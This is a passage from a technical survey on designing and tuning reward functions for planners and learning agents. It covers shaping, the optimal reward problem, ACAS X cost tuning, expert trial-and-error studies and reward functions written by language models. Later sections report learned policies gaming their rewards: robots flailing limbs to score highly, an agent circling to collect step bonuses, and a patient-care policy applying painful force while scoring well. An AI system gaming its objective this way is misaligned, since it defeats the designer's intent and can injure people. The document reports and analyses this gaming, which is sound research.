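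In *Information Particle Filter Tree*, Fischer and Taş (2020) extended the idea to continuous states and observations. Their planner, IPFT, represents a belief by a small set of sampled states (20 in most tests) and adds a reward for reducing the belief's entropy. The table compares IPFT with two planners without this reward. Each planner had one second per decision. The scores count only the original rewards and are averages over 1,000 runs.

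| Planner | Light Dark, steps up to 10 | Continuous Light Dark, steps up to 3 | Laser Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPFT, discounted information gain | 55.4 | 32.3 | −8.9 |
| IPFT, undiscounted information gain | 58.2 | 35.9 | −9.0 |
| POMCPOW | 58.6 | −2.9 | −9.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.4 | −19.6 | −12.0 |

In Light Dark, the agent moves along a line and receives a reward of 100 for stopping at position 0, but loses 100 if it stops anywhere else. It can see its position clearly only near a light at position 10. When it can jump straight from the light to the goal, all the planners do about equally well. When the trip back takes several smaller and noisier steps, only the planner with the information reward goes to the light reliably. In Laser Tag, the agent chases a target, and looking for the target already brings it closer to its reward, so the information reward helps less.

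Unlike PFT-DPW, IPFT also draws new samples on every pass through the tree. But its score fell towards PFT-DPW's as the weight on information approached zero, so the information reward probably accounts for most of the difference. Too large a weight also lowered the score, because the agent gathered information at the expense of its task. The undiscounted version scored slightly better on Light Dark, but it is not potential-based at the γ of 0.95 used here, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

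Researchers have also used shaping in related planners. *Towards Domain-independent Biases for Action Selection* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2018) derives it from a description of the goal, so a designer does not have to write a potential for each robot task. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2015) applies shaping when the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain, using it to guide a real-time search over what the agent might learn about them.

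### The optimal reward problem

A designer can go further and give up the requirement that the optimal policy stay the same. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the best internal reward for a particular agent as

R∗ = the R in a chosen set that maximises E[ objective return | the agent plans with R in this environment ].

The optimal reward R∗ is defined for a particular agent, so two planners with the same task but different search depths may have different optimal rewards. If the candidate rewards include the objective reward, R∗ can't score worse than it, since the designer could always choose the objective reward.

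An unlimited agent gains nothing from R∗, because planning with the objective reward already gives it a policy with the highest possible objective return. An agent that ignores its rewards and acts at random gains nothing either, so only agents between these extremes can benefit.

Sorg shows this with a bird that looks for worms in a small grid of three corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird needs up to eight steps of lookahead to find a plan that reaches the worm. With fewer, it often sees no reward and wanders.

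The internal reward is a weighted sum of the reward for eating and a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns a bonus of 0, and returning to it after ten steps earns 0.9. The bird therefore searches systematically when it can't see a worm within its horizon. The designed reward helped at intermediate depths, and in some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead. It made no difference at depths of eight or more.

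A designed reward can also offset limits other than short lookahead. In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also treated what it saw as the full state, so it did not remember which corridors it had just found empty. With the objective reward, it ate about 0.01 worms per 1,000 steps because it kept returning to the same place to look for food. A bird that moved at random ate 6. With the designed reward, the planning bird ate 74.5, compared with 115.3 for a bird that tracked where the worm might be.

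### Why a leaf evaluation may not be enough

The rewards in the worm experiments depend on where the bird has been, and a leaf evaluation cannot, in general, reproduce such rewards. If two routes lead from the same start to the same final state in the same number of steps, a leaf evaluation adds the same amount to both, while a reward that depends on the states in between can favour one of them.

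This freedom doesn't help a planner that considers every action and chance outcome to a fixed depth. Such a planner's only error comes from ignoring rewards beyond that depth, and using V∗ to evaluate the leaves corrects it. Planners for large problems also make errors inside the tree. Sparse sampling, for example, considers every action but samples only a few of the possible next states for each. Its value estimates are therefore noisy, and taking the maximum of them tends to give a value that is too high.

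Suppose a robot plans three steps ahead with one sample per action and no discounting. If it goes right, it collects 0.6 for certain. If it goes left, it can open one of two doors, each of which gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. All the routes meet in the same cell on the third step. Going left has an expected reward of 0.5, so the robot should go right. But the planner values going left by the better of two samples, which is 1 with probability 0.75. The robot therefore goes left 75% of the time and collects an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525.

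Even a perfect leaf evaluation would not fix this mistake, because every plan ends in the same cell. The designer can fix it by giving the robot an internal reward of 0.5 for opening either door, whatever is behind it. The samples then no longer vary, and the robot always goes right, for 0.6. This correction is an S'-redistribution, so it also preserves the optimal policy as long as the doors' probabilities stay the same, but many other useful corrections do not preserve it.

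UCT's value estimates also average in the poor moves from its early trajectories, an error that Sorg and colleagues call search control bias. This error arises at every depth, so rewards along the trajectory can offset it better than a single value added at the end.

### Learning the reward by policy gradient

The worm experiments searched over two weights, but such a search would be impractical for a reward with hundreds. Policy gradient for reward design (PGRD) adjusts all the weights together while the agent acts. The planner uses the reward to choose actions, so changing a reward weight also changes the policy. If the designer can calculate how each weight affects the choice of action, they can use ordinary methods for improving policies to adjust the weights.

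Let θ be the weights of the internal reward. The method starts with weights that reproduce the objective reward, or with small random ones, and repeats these steps:

1. The agent plans from its current state with the internal reward, which gives a value Q(a) for each action. It also calculates the gradient ∇Q(a), which shows how much each weight contributes to that value.
2. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)). A high τ makes it choose the best-looking action almost every time. The randomness ensures that a small change in a weight makes only a small change in behaviour.
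3. It takes the action and receives the objective reward r.
4. It updates a running record z of how the weights affected its recent choices, where β is between 0 and 1 and a is the chosen action: z ← βz + τ[ ∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b) ], summing over all actions b.
5. It changes the weights in proportion to the objective reward: θ ← θ + αrz, where α is a small learning rate.

Suppose one weight is a bonus for passing through a doorway, and the planner is equally likely to go left or right. Its simulated trajectories pass through the doorway 0.8 times on average after going left and 0.2 times after going right. With τ = 1, choosing left adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the record. If an objective reward of 1 follows, the bonus rises by 0.3α, which makes left more attractive next time. If the reward is −1, the bonus falls. A reward that arrives several steps later has a smaller effect, because β has shrunk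 the record by then.

In UCT, the gradient takes little extra computation when the internal reward is a weighted sum of features. Each component of the gradient is the average discounted total of one feature over the simulated trajectories, which the program can add up alongside the returns. This calculation ignores the fact that changing the rewards also changes which trajectories UCT samples. Sorg and colleagues justify this by noting that the effect disappears as the number of trajectories grows, but the method is meant for searches with too little computation to simulate many trajectories.

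Sorg proves that, with a fixed model and exact planning to a fixed depth, the weights settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum, so better rewards may exist elsewhere. At a depth of one, the internal reward becomes a score for each action, and the method reduces to a standard way of learning a policy.

The same method can compensate for a wrong model, because a sufficiently flexible reward can produce any policy. Sorg gave the bird a model that left out the walls between the corridors. The bird eventually learned to eat at the best possible rate, but took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The bird that looked only one step ahead learned fastest, because it never used the model.

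### Marble mazes and Atari games

Sorg and colleagues compared general rewards with leaf evaluations in 5 × 5 mazes with 8 pits. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It returns to the start after reaching that corner or falling into a pit. In the tests with sparse sampling, each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways, and the planner drew two samples per action. In the tests with UCT, which used 100 trajectories per decision, moves always succeeded, so the main errors came from the search and not from sampling chance outcomes.

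PGRD learned either a general reward, with a separate value for each combination of state, action and next state, or a potential, with one value for each state. The comparison also included potentials that estimated V∗ from experience, and V∗ itself.

General rewards gave the best results with both planners and came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested. Leaf evaluations became less effective as the search grew deeper. With sparse sampling, using the true state values V∗ at the leaves worked better at a depth of one than at a depth of three, because the extra levels added more errors than they removed. At a depth of five, UCT estimated the values above the leaves badly, and the potentials that PGRD learned did better than V∗.

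A maze with 25 cells can be solved exactly, so it doesn't need a designed reward. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) tried PGRD on 25 Atari games, where exact planning is infeasible. A neural network took the last four screens as input and produced a bonus for each action, which UCT added to the change in the game's score. The original PGRD made the network's weights diverge, so they subtracted the average reward from r in the last step to make the updates less erratic.

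For each game, the network trained for up to 5,000 episodes or a million steps. UCT then played each game 20 times with the bonuses fixed, using 100 trajectories of 100 frames per decision. The bonuses improved the score significantly in 18 of the 25 games.

Running the network raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also gave plain UCT more time. One version searched twice as deep and another sampled twice as many trajectories, and both took slightly longer per decision than UCT with bonuses. UCT with bonuses beat the better of these two versions in 15 of the 18 games. The table gives average scores for six games.

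| Game | Plain UCT | With learned bonuses | Twice as deep | Twice as many trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |

In Q*Bert, the player can fall off a pyramid, but the game takes many frames to register the lost life, so a search that stops during the fall does not include the loss. The network learned to give a negative bonus to a move that led over the edge, which let UCT take the loss into account without searching that far ahead. In Asterix and Space Invaders, spending the time on deeper search worked better than computing the bonus.

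The equal-time comparison leaves out training time. That is reasonable for a program that will play for a long time, but a designer with only one game to play could not play 5,000 training games first.

### Paying for the search

Bratman and colleagues count the computation needed to find a good internal reward. They distinguish weak mitigation, where a better internal reward exists, from strong mitigation, where finding and using one works better than spending the same computation on planning. Their agent has a critic, which chooses the internal reward and judges it by the objective reward, and an actor, which plans with the reward it receives. The time both take counts towards each decision, and the scores include the early steps when the critic is still trying bad rewards.

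In a small foraging task with searches between 3 and 11 steps deep, a shallow planner with a critic scored higher than the best plain planner that fitted in the same time when the limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the plain planner scored higher, and at a depth of 11 it was optimal. The threshold was about 8 milliseconds for UCT in a larger foraging task, and about 2 milliseconds when the agent also had a faulty model. When UCT had to learn its model, the version with a critic scored higher at every time limit tested, partly because the critic's rewards encouraged it to explore.

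In a taxi task, the agent had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. A critic that picked one reward for the whole task did poorly. A critic that chose rewards based on the current state did better than plain planning when planning time was below about 4 milliseconds, in effect by setting subgoals such as reaching the passenger. But this second critic also did poorly when the planner was learning its model, perhaps because the planner kept changing while the critic was learning how it responded.

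The largest test was the board game Othello. The internal reward gave each square a positive or negative weight for holding a piece there. At the deepest setting, the critic almost doubled the time per decision, but UCT with a critic still scored higher than plain UCT on both 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards when both had equal time.

Each Othello trial lasted 30,000 games against the same UCT opponent, which gave the critic a long time to learn and may have let it exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The results therefore support learning a reward for a repeated task with little time per decision, but they are weaker evidence that a learned reward would help against an unfamiliar opponent.

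### What the designer gives up

An internal reward of this kind no longer represents the designer's goal. In one of Sorg's experiments, a learning agent could eat bait, worth 0.04 to the designer, or use it to catch fish worth 1 each. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. Although the designer valued fish more, the best internal reward for agents with lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps made bait very attractive and fish very unpleasant, because the agents would have had too little time left to benefit from fishing.

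A reward that helps a limited agent can be harmful after the agent is upgraded. The bird that could not see distant worms did best with a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on trying actions it had not taken recently. If better sensors and a proper model let the bird find every worm directly, these weights would still reward it far more for touring the grid than for eating. Potential-based shaping carries less risk because the planner approaches the optimal policy for the original reward as its search gets deeper. With a general internal reward, deeper search makes the planner better at maximising that internal reward instead of the original one.

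Such rewards can still carry over between tasks if the agent keeps the same weakness. Sorg penalised a bird with a faulty model for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong. He tuned the reward separately in two worlds, one with a dark room where the bird lost track of its position and one with a fan that blew it off course. In the fan world, the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward tuned in the dark-room world, compared with 80.6 with the reward tuned in the fan world and 33.5 with the objective reward.

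A designer who uses an internal reward should therefore also record the objective reward and the search depth, time limit and model for which the internal reward was tuned. If the depth, time limit or model changes, the designer should first compare the internal reward with the objective reward alone, since the new planner may no longer need the correction.

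## Tuning reward functions by trial and error

Most designers find a reward function by trial and error. They choose weights, run the planner or train an agent, watch what it does, then change the weights and repeat. Knox and colleagues found that all eight driving-research teams that described their process had tuned their rewards this way. Shi and Knox's framework would replace much of this loop with questions about preferences. The loop is easiest to follow with a planner that can solve its whole problem, because any bad behaviour must then come from the rewards or the model, not from a search that stopped early.

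### Setting the costs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Large airliners worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed ACAS X to replace it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the new system as an MDP with up to 10 million states, which represent the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilots. A near-collision carries a large penalty, while alerting the pilots, reversing an earlier instruction or telling them to climb or descend faster carries a small one. Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the aircraft carries the results as a table.

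The small penalties matter because, as one developer told the Flight Safety Foundation, a system that alerted pilots constantly could in theory be perfectly safe. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near-collision and 100 for an alert. If we ignore later penalties, the planner alerts the pilots when doing so lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Doubling the alert penalty raises the threshold to two points. Pilots then get fewer alerts but lose some protection in encounters that fall between the two thresholds, so the designers have to check safety again after every such change.

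Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a new table, simulated ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters, ranked the faults, and changed the reward values most closely related to them. To measure safety, they simulated millions of encounters using a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. To measure disruption, they used more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports, and examined hundreds of them individually.

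| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Last version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of near-collision | lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | fewer | 59% fewer |
| Instructions to climb or descend | more | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | nearly five times as many | 65% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, Holland and colleagues give the final reductions as 50% for alerts and 68% for reversals.)

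The first version was already safer than TCAS, but pilots would have found it hard to trust. In one encounter it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. ACAS X chooses an action every second, so when the penalty for a reversal is small, a small change in the estimated risk can justify another one. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. An infinite penalty acts as a constraint, because no reduction in risk can outweigh it. To apply it, the planner needs a state that records whether a reversal has already happened.

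The first three versions alerted pilots less often than TCAS but told them to climb or descend more often. To correct this, the team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one advised. Telling a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute then incurred a larger penalty than telling it to stay level. ACAS X now starts with the mildest instruction predicted to be safe and strengthens it if necessary. As a result, it strengthens its instructions 6% more often than TCAS, which tends to start with a strong instruction and weaken it later.

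In the final simulations, for every 1,000 near-collisions that occurred without either system, 36 occurred with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. The evidence on alerts is weaker than the evidence on safety because the team reported results for the same recordings it had used for tuning. The recordings also came from a programme that monitors TCAS instructions, so they probably include few encounters in which TCAS gave no alert but ACAS X would have.

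A computer can do some of the tuning through surrogate modelling, which fits a fast approximation to the simulations already run, then uses it to choose which settings to try next. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) applies this method to landings on parallel runways, where the collision avoidance system TCAS alerts so often that pilots often turn its instructions off.

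### Tuning for several environments

Changing a reward to correct a planner's behaviour in one environment can spoil it in another. Suppose the delivery robot works in two buildings. In the first, a short route saves 6 steps but adds a 5% risk of a crash, and the designer wants the robot to avoid it. As before, the delivery reward R plus the crash penalty C must be above 120. In the second building, a short route saves 10 steps and adds a 2% risk, and the designer wants the robot to take it, so R + C must be below 500. A designer who tunes only in the first building might settle on a sum of 1,000, which is too high for the second, while tuning only in the second might lead to 50, which is too low for the first.

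Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer set a separate reward for each environment and then treat each one as evidence about the true reward. They assume that the designer is more likely to choose weights w̃ in environment M if the resulting plan scores well under the true weights w:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp( β × the return, under w, of the best plan for w̃ in M )

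A higher β means greater trust in the designer. Multiplying these probabilities across the environments shows which true weights best explain all the designer's choices. For the delivery robot, the values 1,000 and 50 together make a true R + C between 120 and 500 more likely, although neither value lies in that range.

In Ratner and colleagues' user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them. Combining the separate rewards also produced a reward that lost 69.8% less return in new environments. In the grid-world study, 30 people recruited online worked with five environments. The researchers showed them the correct path and asked for a reward that would produce it, so the study did not test the harder task of deciding what the robot should do. Separate design helped most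 when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as designing one reward for all environments.

### How experts tuned a simple reward

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. To see what trial and error leads to, the researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

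The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

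A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. All but one of the participants still added other incentives.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, so the results did not depend on the participants' learning algorithms. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants, or 53%, had specified the task wrongly for at least one layout.

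The usual cause was judging how good each state was on its own, without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking without ever eating, which can collect up to 200 × 0.3 = 60, even though the ranking of the four states seems reasonable. In the interviews, 83% of participants judged states this way at some point, while only about 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

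Many participants also rejected a reward that would have worked better with a different algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid in at least the easy layout. They trained agents with every reward these participants had tried, using three standard deep-learning algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm.

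Their threshold for a clear difference was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of just four steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, then submitted one that gave 0.2.

They also tested thousands of reward functions without human participants. The table shows how similar the rankings of these functions were when the learning settings or algorithm changed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

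| Change | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Each result is an average of only ten training runs, and random variation between runs lowers the correlation. Changing the discount factor can also change a reward's optimal policy, so some of the difference comes from the task, not the learner. Still, the best reward differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

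Chance can mislead someone tuning a reward function. In one of the most extreme differences, a reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still statistically significant but little more than half as large.

Unlike Sorg, who deliberately fitted rewards to particular agents, the participants had made their rewards depend on an algorithm without knowing it.

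### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

Training an agent to test every reward takes time, and the result depends partly on the algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person says which trajectory in each of several pairs is better, and a program calculates which has the higher return under the proposed reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two sets of answers agree:

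TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs whose order under the reward matches the person's ranking, and Q is the number whose order is reversed. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that receives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Risky driving that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, though a person would probably prefer to stay parked. These four options form six pairs. If the reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five, TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

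The designer can correct the ranking by increasing the penalty for crashing. Risky driving is worth 9 plus a tenth of the return for a crash, so it ranks below staying parked when the crash return is less than −90. At −90 the two options tie, which gives a TAC of 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. At −100, TAC is 1.

The score is also 1 with a crash penalty of −1,000,000, so a perfect score doesn't determine the penalty. The person would also need to compare staying parked with smaller risks of a crash. For example, if they would accept one crash in 1,000 trips, the return for a crash must be above −9,990.

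Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change TAC, and that potential-based shaping doesn't change it either if the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. TAC is therefore suitable for checking which behaviour a reward favours, but not whether a planner with limited search will find that behaviour.

In the first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward values, 93% when they also saw TAC, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. They rated their mental workload at 3.19 out of 7 with the reward values alone, 1.96 with TAC added, and 1.83 with both TAC and the plot.

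Muslimani and colleagues ranked the 12 trajectories behind the TAC score by the task's performance measure rather than by human judgement, and they used the same measure to decide which reward was better. TAC therefore gave participants indirect information about the right answer. The study shows that practitioners can use such a score, but it gives less evidence of how well TAC works with a person's own, less consistent preferences.

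Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a harder tuning task. Eleven practitioners had to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better video in each pair. All participants saw 15 pairs, with each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six participants also saw TAC.

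Agents trained with the final rewards from participants who had TAC landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those from participants without it (p = 0.042). Participants with TAC also reported a 30% lower workload, but still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The groups were very small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which in a group of five means that one person's reward led to a landing almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled.

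Because so much manual work remained, Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, which learns a reward from the comparisons. For each pair, let Δ be the return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other. Soft-TAC minimises the average of

1 − tanh(αΔ),

where α controls how sharply the function responds to differences in return. The loss for one pair can never exceed 2, even if the reward strongly disagrees with the person's answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a difference of 100 in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 100, so a few mistaken answers can have a large effect. Rewards learned with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than those learned with cross-entropy on three simulated control tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they led to more distinct driving styles.

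### Language models that write rewards

A language model can write and revise reward functions in place of a human designer. Most recent work of this kind builds on Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and prompts it to write several reward functions in Python. It trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. The model then receives a summary of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and writes new versions. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, eight rewards led to success rates ranging from 0 to 89%.

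Researchers have proposed many variations, but they tested them on different tasks and with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. It divides the loop into five stages: the model writes rewards, and the program checks them for errors, trains policies, evaluates the results and selects which rewards to develop further. BIRD includes 14 methods and compares six of them.

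| Method | How it judges a reward | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | benchmark's score | revises the best reward |
| REvolve | benchmark's score | keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones |
| R∗ | benchmark's score | exchanges terms between rewards and refits their weights |
| RF-Agent | benchmark's score | searches a tree of rewards with UCT |
| CARD | no ranking | revises one reward per round, using training results |
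| RDA | ratings of video frames by a vision-language model | revises the best reward |

The comparison used 21 simulated robotics tasks from four collections, covering arm movements, simple locomotion, care for patients, and humanoid walking and crawling. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote all the rewards without access to those supplied with the tasks. Every method except CARD had five rounds of eight rewards, so it trained 40 policies per search. CARD trained only four and ran on two of the collections.

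REvolve did best overall, although RDA did better on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights. The revised rewards did not become more similar to those supplied with the tasks, even when the policies improved.

A separate test with Eureka compared ways of generating 16 reward functions on ten robot-arm tasks. On seven tasks, it made little difference whether the model wrote them all at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback between rounds helped.

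### Which design choices helped

The BIRD researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, adding each one to the versions of Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. They used nine tasks and five runs per setting. Only four choices clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its conversation as context
- evaluating the policy from the point in training when it scored highest under its own reward
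- judging rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- summarising the feedback sent to the language model.

The more elaborate choices, such as keeping a population of 16 rewards or evolving them in separate groups, showed no clear benefit. Neither did feedback on each term in the reward, which is a central part of Eureka. With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level, perhaps one choice would appear to help by chance, so the four that did appear to help may not all help elsewhere.

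The researchers also built two methods of their own. They started with RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks that earlier methods had not fully solved. The result, ERA-U, adds five features to RDA:

- The language model describes its plan before it writes the code.
- The program evaluates the policy from its best point under its own reward.
- The vision-language model gives each policy two continuous scores.
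- It sees numerical information about the robot's state as well as images.
- The program keeps the current reward until a new one beats it.

ERA-S is identical, except that it ranks policies by the rewards supplied with the tasks instead of the vision-language model's ratings.

ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second in an overall rating based on comparisons between individual runs. Their ranks stayed the same when the researchers excluded every task used during development. But ERA-S had the highest average on only 9 of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed, and an earlier method was best on 7. All the searches used the same language model, so the ranking may change with a different one.

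### High scores for unnatural movement

Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each robot had completed its task and how natural its movement looked. Of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward supplied with the task. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, with the robots typically flailing their limbs.

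The panel was only two people from the research team, but the BIRD researchers also tested the reference rewards directly. They wrote simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these programs earned comparable rewards. The reference rewards are therefore at least partly at fault. A better search for rewards could make the problem worse if it uses scores from the reference rewards to choose the best policy.

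Watching the robot is not always enough either. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact forces are hard to see on video. Human ratings of task completion had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on the robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks. The vision-language model's ratings were least accurate for high-scoring policies, which a tuner most needs to tell apart.

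### When generated rewards fail in sparse tasks

Language models can also write rewards that distract an agent from its task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines this in grid worlds where the agent gets a reward only at the end. The two most common faults were frequent small rewards that outweighed the goal, and misunderstandings of the simulator, such as using the wrong number for an action. In DoorKey, one generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so without discounting, 50 steps earned 1, about as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

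The proposed remedy is to train the agent briefly, check for signs of these faults and ask the language model to revise the reward, up to three times. For instance, a high shaped reward with a low success rate suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First generated reward | Revised reward | Reward written by a person |
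|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a great deal in the first two tasks, but in LavaGap and FourRooms the agent did better with no added reward. Tuning should therefore always include a comparison with the unshaped reward.

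The diagnosis accounted for only part of the large gains. When the language model received the success rate and average reward but no description of possible faults, it reached 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common faults, without identifying which one had occurred, raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a further test, the prompt for the first attempt also included this list and a full description of the simulator. Revision then gave no statistically significant benefit in any of the six comparisons, which covered three language models on two tasks, after correction for multiple tests. A better initial prompt can therefore provide much of the improvement.

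The automatic warnings can also do harm. In a test with only three runs, removing the warning about high reward with low success raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because the warning had prompted changes to rewards that were already working.

In DoorKey, an estimated 96% of the variation in success came from differences between the reward functions the language model wrote, and very little came from randomness in training. When the reward function matters this much, someone tuning it learns more by generating another one than by training again with the same one.

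### What to hold fixed, record and retest

A tuner should choose the measure of success and the test cases before trying any rewards. The test cases should include awkward ones, such as the opposite corners in Hungry-Thirsty, and the tuner should set some aside until the end. While comparing rewards, the tuner should keep the algorithm, discount factor, search depth, exploration constant and computing time fixed. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether an improvement came from the reward. ACAS X's designers also ran TCAS on the same encounters in every round as a fixed point of comparison.

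The log should include every reward tried, even those rejected, since one of them may work better with a different algorithm. For each reward, it should record the settings, the random seeds, the results under the objective reward, and the fault the change was meant to correct.

The best result in the log will usually look better than it is. Suppose ten rewards are equally good, and each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 7.7 points above the true rate on average. Running the best few rewards again with new random seeds gives a fairer comparison.

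The last step is to test these rewards with another algorithm. For a planner, a good choice is value iteration on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly. Both planners are then compared on the objective reward.

| Exact planner | Planner in use | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | The reward works for both planners. |
| good | poor | The search is too short, or the reward scale doesn't suit it. |
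| poor | good | The reward is compensating for a weakness in the planner. |
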